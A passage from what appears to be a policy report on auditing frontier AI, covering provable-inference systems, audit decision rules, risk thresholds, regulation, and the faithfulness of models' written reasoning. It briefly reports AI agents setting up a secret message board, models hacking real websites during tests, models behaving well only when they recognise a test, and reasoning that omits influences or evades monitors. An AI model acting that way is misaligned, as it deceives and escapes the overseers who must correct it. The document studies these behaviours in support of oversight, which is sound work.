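This shortcut saves work, but the checker still sees the matrices. A zero-knowledge system adds secrecy roughly as follows. The developer commits to the weights and intermediate results before learning the random numbers, so it can't choose errors that the check would miss. It then answers with masked values that let the checker test whether the equations hold without recovering the weights. In practice the random numbers usually come from hashing the commitments, so the developer can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

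*NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves a model's calculation one layer at a time. A chain of hashes ties each layer's output to the next layer's input, so the developer can't combine layers from different calculations. Separate computers can then prove different layers at once. For a 12-layer model, which is tiny by current standards, checking the full set of proofs takes about 22 milliseconds.

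In *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article, Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued for using such proofs in public oversight of automated decisions by governments and companies, such as who gets a visa or whose tax return is audited. They wrote that publishing the source code, as critics often demanded, is neither necessary nor sufficient. A reader can't tell whether the published code is the code that made the decision, and may not be able to predict what it does by reading it. Publication can also help people evade a legitimate rule. For example, tax cheats could avoid an audit if they knew exactly how the tax authority chose returns.

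Under one proposal, an organisation would commit to its decision rule before using it. Each person would then get a proof that the committed rule, applied to their own data, produced their result. People could check that the organisation hadn't changed the rule for them, and a court or oversight body could still examine the rule in private.

The argument is convincing about consistency, which publication alone can't establish. It doesn't show whether the rule is good, as Kroll and colleagues recognised, so their scheme keeps a role for an oversight body. Judging the rule is harder with a language model. A judge can read a rule for choosing tax returns and decide whether it is fair, but the "rule" in a language model is billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret. The proof could replace publication of the weights as evidence that everyone got the same model, but an auditor would still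 have to test how the model behaves.

### FlashProve

For years such proofs were far too slow for large language models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single processor core.

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. This would expose a company that quietly switched customers to a cheaper model. It would also let an outside evaluator confirm that the model it tested is the one the public uses. Finally, it would rule out the kind of swapped answer that the probes built by Goyal and colleagues could detect only some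 of the time.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these measurements:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
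| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Overhead compared with normal running | About 72 times per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

No company would accept a 72-fold increase in the computing needed for every response, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. At the measured speed, one GPU could prove 3,000 responses of 1,024 tokens in about eight hours. The proofs would fill 56 GB, and the auditor could check them in about 14 hours. A developer could also keep its records and prove a random one in every thousand of the responses it gives customers, which would add about 7 percent to its computing. This would probably catch a company that swapped models often, provided that someone else chose which responses to prove.

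Proofs that don't hide the weights are unsuitable for closed models, even if each one reveals very little. *Sable* (2026) presents a proof system that is not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so seven audits of 3,000 responses each would be enough. *Sable* therefore recommends the system for auditing open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

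FlashProve is also unfinished. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol accepts only true statements and keeps the weights hidden. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly. The team has not formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A mistake in that program shouldn't let a false claim through, because the checking program would reject it, but it could leak information about the weights. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling the work "intermediate progress". *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

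A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions can produce different outputs in long texts or when two words are almost equally likely. An honest provider would then be unable to prove its own answer and, worse, the failure would reveal something about the hidden calculation.

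Song, an independent researcher, has built an alternative that checks random samples of the calculation the service actually ran and allows for rounding. On the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. There is also much less evidence that the system works at scale. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took seven and a half minutes of GPU time. For now, an auditor has to choose between an exact proof about a close copy of the service and a looser proof about the service itself.

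Both systems concern the use of a finished model. Regulators would also like to verify claims about training, because laws such as SB 53 apply only above a certain amount of computing and rely on developers to report it. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that a developer could commit to its training plan beforehand and to intermediate results during the run, then prove that they match. Monitoring traffic between its machines would help reveal computing it had left out. This is still a design, and it faces the same problem as the ninth log file, because a proof about one training run can't show that the company didn't have another one elsewhere.

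### Questions nobody has written down

All of these methods need a precise statement to prove. "This model scored 94 percent on this test" is precise enough for trusted hardware, and "this model wrote this answer" is precise enough for FlashProve. Proving either statement doesn't show that the test was a good one. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, FlashProve would correctly prove that the same weights were later used to serve the public, but the model might still behave worse in public use. The filters around a model can also change after the audit without affecting a proof about its weights. If the model is an agent, the proof doesn't show that the web pages and tool results it received were genuine.

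In July, an investigator would have wanted OpenAI to prove a statement such as "The agents did not set up a secret message board", but nobody had thought to ask for it. The investigators discovered that they had misread the name "PHASEONE" only by getting more transcripts and looking again. They could not have learned from a hash or a signed score that they needed to do this.

Proofs can still make this exploratory work more reliable. Before a visit, the developer could commit to its logs, so the evaluators would know nobody had edited them afterwards. Once the evaluators found a problem, they could turn it into a fixed test, such as one that gives a group of agents impossible tasks and a shared server. The developer could run that test on trusted hardware for each new model, without inviting the evaluators back every time or showing them the weights. The evaluators would have to keep revising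 the test, because a developer that knows what it looks for can train its models to pass.

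## How audit findings lead to decisions and limits

An evaluator can find a serious problem, prove it beyond dispute and then watch the developer carry on as before. A finding changes what a developer does only if there is a control structure, meaning a rule or body that turns findings into decisions. A complete one has six parts. Suppose a company says that its monitoring would catch an AI agent that tried to sabotage its code:

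1. Before the audit, the company commits to a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that its monitors catch at least 95 percent of sabotage attempts.
2. It sets a threshold at which action is due, such as a catch rate below 90 percent.
3. It states how strong the evidence must be. For example, an outside team might plant 300 attempts of kinds the company hasn't seen.
4. It names the person or body that decides.
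5. It attaches an action and a deadline, such as removing the agents' access to training code within 48 hours.
6. Someone other than the decision-maker checks that this happened.

If the monitors catch 276 of the 300 attempts, the catch rate is 92 percent. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 89 percent. The company can then say it met the 90 percent threshold, while a critic can object that the result doesn't prove it. The rule has to specify in advance whether the threshold applies to the estimate or to the bottom of its range. Otherwise the decision-maker can pick whichever reading suits the release schedule.

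### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to tell readers how much confidence an audit supports. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. An AAL-3 auditor assumes even less, and an AAL-4 auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would change the conclusions.

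They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, so no current audit can rule out determined deception. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, because it covered the company's research as a whole and drew on much unpublished data. But Anthropic could refuse requests, and METR didn't run the unreleased models itself.

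A low assurance level weakens reassuring findings more than alarming ones. If an auditor with only chat access gets a model to give usable instructions for a weapon, the company is unlikely to have faked the answer, and the finding is enough to justify a fix. But an auditor who reports no sign of sabotage is trusting that the logs are complete and that the tested model is the real one. A decision to allow something risky should therefore require a higher assurance level than a decision to restrict it.

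Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops holding. For example, a finding that agents can't tamper with training code would lapse as soon as the company let them edit it. The company would then need a new audit before it could rely on the claim again.

### Safety cases

An audit can produce dozens of findings, and someone has to show what they mean as a whole. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, the operator must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The regulator checks the argument for weaknesses.

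Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an argument of this kind, which concludes that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Misalignment here roughly means behaviour that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, which Mowshowitz goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It then splits each risk into the chance that the problem exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop.

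Setting out the argument this way shows which claims matter most. Claim 1 is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", such as the ability to reason towards a harmful goal without showing it in their written thoughts. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

A hypothetical example shows how much a risk estimate can depend on a single claim. Suppose that if Claim 1 is true, the chance of dangerous hidden misalignment is 1 in 1,000 and safeguards would fail to prevent a tenth of the harm. If Claim 1 is false, tests and monitors are less reliable, so the chance might be 1 in 100 and safeguards might fail to prevent nine tenths of the harm. The risk is then 90 times as high. For someone who is 95 percent sure of Claim 1, the overall risk is 0.95 + 0.05 × 90, or about 5.5, times what it would be if the claim were certain. More than four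 fifths of that total comes from the small chance that the claim is wrong, so an auditor with limited time should start by checking Claim 1.

A safety case can also fail because its author left something out. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic lists eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe and treats ruling them out as nearly enough to show the model is safe. He also doubts that the company would notice a model going wrong. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI.

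Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk "low", up from "very low". Mowshowitz notes that these words have no strict definition. Without one, a safety case that concludes with such a rating can inform a decision but can't trigger it.

### Internal audit and the board

Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as a function within a company that checks its governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. The auditors therefore don't depend on the managers whose work they check. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The Code doesn't require an internal audit department for this.

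Audits of a model go out of date fastest and interfere most with its release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a yearly model audit would happen only about once every three releases. Governance audits, which examine questions such as who can override a safety committee, are cheaper and stay valid longer.

Internal auditors are especially well placed to check whether the company carried out an action. An outside evaluator may have left by the time the deadline passes, but an internal auditor can check a month later whether the agents lost their access. The board can still ignore internal auditors' findings, and the public may never learn of them. Gomez and colleagues also cite a concern that auditors will struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

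Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, the board gets quarterly updates on staff reports that the company may have broken the policy. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that automates AI research, because such automation could make many other dangers develop much faster. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

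The August report measures how close the models are to replacing staff. Anthropic tested whether they could find the causes of problems that its staff had already solved. The most capable, an internal model called Model 2, succeeded on 62.8 percent of the problems. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a score of about 85 percent would indicate that a model could replace its researchers.

Acceleration is harder to define. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in its best extended period before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if better methods and more computing power together used to have the effect of a 9-fold increase in computing each year, the doubled rate would give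 an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

According to the policy, doubling the rate of overall progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that researchers might have to work about ten times as fast to keep progress at double its old rate, because progress also depends on computing power and each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

Even an 81-fold increase is far below the growth that worries Anthropic most, which is a thousandfold to ten-billion-fold increase within a year. Anthropic therefore calls the threshold a "potential early warning".

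Anthropic changed the threshold's definition in April and again on July 8, a week before the date for which the August report assesses its models. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't crossed if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays the same because other factors have slowed. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without speeding up. That is a reasonable point about what the threshold should measure, but the timing of the change invites suspicion. Mowshowitz expects developers to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a crossing may be close.

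### The public and private estimates

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this for investors.

Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

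METR published its review on November 5. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic and METR could both be right, since the true value could be just over 2 even if the estimate is just under it. With an estimate of 1.97 and a hypothetical standard error of 0.3, which is modest for a quantity this hard to measure, there is about a 46 percent chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, though not to zero.

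The disagreement is therefore mostly about the burden of proof. An estimate of 1.97 passes if the threshold counts as crossed only when Anthropic determines that progress has doubled. It fails if Anthropic must be 90 percent confident that it is below the threshold, because with the same standard error that would require an estimate of about 1.6 or less. Anthropic's 2024 policy was closer to the stricter rule, since it required an affirmative case that models were "sufficiently far" from its thresholds. The current wording doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable.

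### Who decides when the number is private

The table compares Anthropic's rule on acceleration with the six parts of a complete control structure.

| Part | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI has not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress |
| Threshold | Twice the expected pace and twice the best earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of AI |
| Strength of evidence | Not specified |
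| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Action and deadline | Four safeguards, which Anthropic plans to have ready by the time it reaches the threshold |
| Check | A risk report every three to six months; outside review in some cases |

The two decision-makers are Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish, both co-founders of Anthropic. After they approve a risk report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. At least 200 employees can read the full report and object, but they have no vote. METR also saw the number and had no vote.

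The safeguards are ambitious research on security, comprehensive logging of AI development, systematic tests of the models' alignment, and an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is not close to completing them all. If he is right, Anthropic could not declare the threshold crossed without also admitting that it had missed its own target, so it would have a reason to prefer a reading just below 2.

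The rule for outside review is also circular. Anthropic must get one when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a model has crossed, so outside review is guaranteed only after the company has made the decision that reviewers would want to check. The Trust can also demand a review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the automated research section under a separate agreement with Anthropic.

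A mandatory review would have given readers more. The reviewer would have to judge whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were sound and whether the redactions fairly balanced those reasons against the public's interest in transparency. It would receive the report with only the legally required redactions and could publish anything except confidential information. Such a review would come close to certifying the redactions, but whether readers got one depended on whether Anthropic placed itself above or below 2.

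METR's criticism has changed what Anthropic writes. METR reviewed the February report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines described in an updated review.

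The clearest change after the August report was also in the wording. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, writing for herself, thinks it already has, citing the heavily redacted assessment in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Scripps News reported that finding to a wider audience in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

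Even a declared crossing would not necessarily have stopped a model. Anthropic promises to delay development or release only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk. Otherwise it would only "strongly consider" a pause. Its reason is that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but an auditor working inside Anthropic can't see how close its rivals are or how safe their models are. Someone with access to several companies, probably a regulator, would have to establish those facts.

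### What the EU can order

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission make the decision instead of the developer. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for measures against a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU, which is a lower standard than proof that harm will occur. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any promises the developer offers there legally binding.

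Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request, supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must let the developer respond before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

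These powers have two weaknesses in a case like Anthropic's. The Act sets no threshold for automated research, so the Commission would have to argue that a doubling of progress was itself a serious concern. The Act's recitals also exempt models that a developer uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Anthropic intends Model 2 for internal use only. Lawyers could dispute whether the exemption covers a model that helps build the next commercial one, but a power to recall products is poorly suited to a model that was never for sale.

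### The American proposals

The United States has no comparable federal law. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act has the broadest backing so far. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office, names three Democratic and three Republican sponsors. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the government could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, so it could suspend a model like Model 2. As introduced, the bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports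 and risk disclosures. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials and developers would have no fixed threshold of danger for suspending a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so if the evidence were evenly balanced, it could not release the model. But approval at release comes too late for the risk METR was examining, since a model can speed up research inside a company for months before the company applies to release it.

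The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is a long time if the pace of progress at the leading companies really has doubled.

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. METR's finding that the warning threshold had plausibly been crossed would fail that test, because METR thought the risk of catastrophe was low. A warning is useful because it comes before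 the danger is imminent, but the government couldn't have used this one to block a model under the bill. The requirement does protect developers from officials who want to punish a company for political reasons, but a court could provide the same protection while applying a lower standard, such as the EU's "serious and substantiated concern".

| Arrangement | Who can stop a model | On what proof |
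|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Their own judgement |
| EU AI Act, in force | The Commission; the Court of Justice can review its decisions | For measures against a risk, a serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | The federal government | A judgement that the model is dangerous, with no binding federal standard |
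| MONITOR Act, proposed | The federal government, by withholding approval | The developer has to satisfy the regulator before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The federal government | A judgement that the model is dangerous, with evaluators inside the company |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |

The power to stop models depends on the capacity of the office that uses it. Under a proposed framework, the US government's testing centre would assess models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, argues that this requirement would bind only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. The Institute notes that there are only about five leading developers, so having the government run assessments might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing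 industry from scratch.

A rough calculation supports this. If five developers each made a major release every 110 days, the centre would have about 17 to audit each year. If each audit took 20 working days, the minimum Charnock and colleagues recommended, two full-time teams could handle them. Internal models would add to this work, and the centre would need people who could earn much more working for the developers.

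The Institute also thinks liability for severe harms would give a developer's other duties real consequences, but that the framework lists it as a single principle without explaining it. Liability is useful because it doesn't need an official to act first. It works less well for the worst outcomes, because a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a true catastrophe.

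### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required independent audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must have the software audited every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and requires no action. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software unless someone brings a case under another law.

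For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't say how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software is covered. An employer with no published audit might be ignoring the law, might not use such software, or might have decided that its software assists too little to be covered. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

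The city's enforcement did little to settle the matter. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but about three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer used.

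Anthropic's threshold has the same flaw as the New York law, since the party under scrutiny decides whether the rule applies to it. New York's penalty is also low, at most $500 for a first violation. In both cases, outsiders can infer very little from silence. A law on frontier models could avoid this by requiring every developer above a certain size to file its estimate with the regulator, even those that believe they are well below the threshold.

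### Penalties and candour

Strict consequences can also make audits worse. If a bad finding automatically stops a product or leads to a fine, a developer has reason to share less, run fewer tests and avoid writing down its doubts. If it could halt the company's work, a lawyer would advise deleting a sentence like Anthropic's private admission that it might have passed a factor of 2. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes an early version of the FRONTIER proposal with licensed auditors and a penalty of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, complained that the proposal's audits and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk.

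The worry is strongest where access is voluntary. If an audit has a 10 percent chance of leading to a $300 million penalty, allowing it has an expected cost of $30 million, while refusing it costs nothing. But if refusing also costs $300 million, allowing the audit is much cheaper. The EU's single limit for fines works roughly this way, because hiding evidence can cost as much as ignoring an order. Such a rule needs a legal right of access, since regulators can't fine a company for refusing a voluntary audit. The penalty must also be large enough to matter to the company. A $1 million fine is at most half a percent of the $200 million or more that Anthropic expects to spend in an average year on its partnership with Accenture.

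Auditors have their own reasons to be cautious about declaring that a threshold has been crossed. Doing so may cost a company billions, and the auditor could face a lawsuit or lose access to every developer. METR has acknowledged that its wish to keep good relations with companies affected some of its judgement calls, even though its findings had no automatic consequences at the time. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice.

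Separating the estimate from the decision would also help. The auditor could report a range and a probability, such as a 40 percent chance that progress has doubled, and a regulator could apply a rule that sets the response for that probability. An auditor who knew the rule might still skew the estimate, so the regulator should compare estimates from more than one auditor.

Milder actions at lower levels would reduce the pressure on everyone. Anthropic's policy already suggests that earlier thresholds, which are easier to measure, could trigger less demanding safeguards. For example, a developer with an estimate of 1.6 could be required to give the regulator its full evidence within two weeks and accept an outside review. At 2, it could have 30 days to show that its safeguards were working, and would have to stop using its most capable models for autonomous research if it couldn't. A developer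 would have much less reason to hide an estimate of 1.6 if it led only to a review.

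## How far an AI system's account of itself can be trusted

Auditors could work much faster if they could ask an AI system what it did and why, and trust the answer. Some conclusions already depend on that kind of trust. METR and Redwood explained the attack on Hugging Face largely by reading the agents' raw reasoning. Anthropic's safety case relies on its models being unable to reason towards a harmful goal without showing it in writing.

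A self-explanation is an AI system's own account of what it did and why. It is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the behaviour. A sensible explanation can still be unfaithful. Suppose a lending model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but its explanation cites her low income. Her income may be low, and may even justify the rejection, but it wasn't the cause.

Auditors may see three kinds of self-explanation, as well as descriptions of a model's activations that a separate tool has written:

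| Text | Access needed | A way to test it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before an answer | Raw reasoning | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it | Leaves out a cause |
| Explanation given afterwards | Permission to ask follow-up questions | Change the factor it cites and run the task again | Offers a plausible story |
| Report of an internal state | A chat window to ask; activations to check | Insert a known pattern into the activations and ask about it | Misses the pattern or invents details |
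| A tool's translation of activations | Activations and the trained tool | Change what the activations should contain and see whether the text changes | Adds false details of the tool's own |

A tool, not the model, writes the translation, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that the model is honest. But a false statement in the translation isn't evidence that the model lied, and the auditor has to check the tool as well as the model.

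### Planted hints

The best-known test of written reasoning comes from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied a version of it to 12 open-weight models:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
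3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues found that when models used a hint in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. When training rewarded models for using the hints, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

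Young's results from 2026 look better. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 (69.7 percent) of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for a ByteDance model to 89.9 percent for a recent DeepSeek model, and had little to do with model size.

Much of the apparent improvement may come from differences in the test. R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's version, almost twice its earlier score, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge counted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. The choice of judge also makes a large difference when the transcripts are the same. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, but a keyword search backed by a panel of three other AI models put the overall rate at 82.6 percent. Under that method, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 percent and from seventh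 place to first. An auditor therefore learns very little from a developer's claim that its model's reasoning is "90 percent faithful" unless the developer also describes the hints and the judge.

How often models acknowledge an influence also depends on its kind. They acknowledged a hint from a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 35.5 percent of the time. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore be better for catching cheating than for catching undue deference, though the stolen-key hint also included an explicit instruction to use the information.

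Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers that users see. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An auditor who sees only the answers would miss about two thirds of these mentions on average. This is a good argument for including raw reasoning in even the most basic level of access.

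A planted hint tests only one influence, which the researcher already knows about. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length did better than others on such checks, but still weren't entirely faithful.

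### When the reasoning does real work

Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text.

Findings on whether a model's written reasoning is faithful depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but also that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly finds that a task's difficulty affects how much the reasoning influences the answer. An auditor can therefore expect to learn more from the reasoning behind a long cyberattack than from that behind a quick, biased judgement about a job applicant.

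This advantage shrinks as models learn to do harder tasks without writing anything down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This skill is only part of the ability to plot without written reasoning, which Anthropic's August safety case said its models probably lacked. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, so an auditor would need to check that claim again for the new model.

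Reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful to be useful. It is monitorable if a person or a second AI model can read it and detect the behaviour in question. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this distinction, and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, introduced a set of tests for it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains the three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the model's input in a way that alters its behaviour, and the monitor tries to find the influence in the reasoning.
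- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor looks for the one the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor tries to tell from the reasoning whether the result has a certain property, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible coding task.

According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), OpenAI's score multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

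Longer reasoning generally scores better on monitorability, but newer models don't always score better than older ones. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A good result on one test may not carry over to another. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models' monitorability with how well they could follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning, and found that the relationship depended on the instructions and the monitoring test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that different measures of faithfulness are related, but training a model to improve on one doesn't improve the others equally. Penalising a model during training for what it writes can also make the writing less informative, because the model may stop mentioning a behaviour but continue doing it.

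### Explanations after the event

An auditor can always ask a model why it did something and get an answer with almost no effort, but the model may just reread the transcript and write a plausible reason for the actions recorded there.

An auditor with only black-box access can test an explanation by changing the factor it presents as decisive and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, uses this check. If the lending model's explanation for a refusal is low income, the auditor can double the income stated in the application and resubmit it. Another refusal would show that the explanation was at best incomplete.

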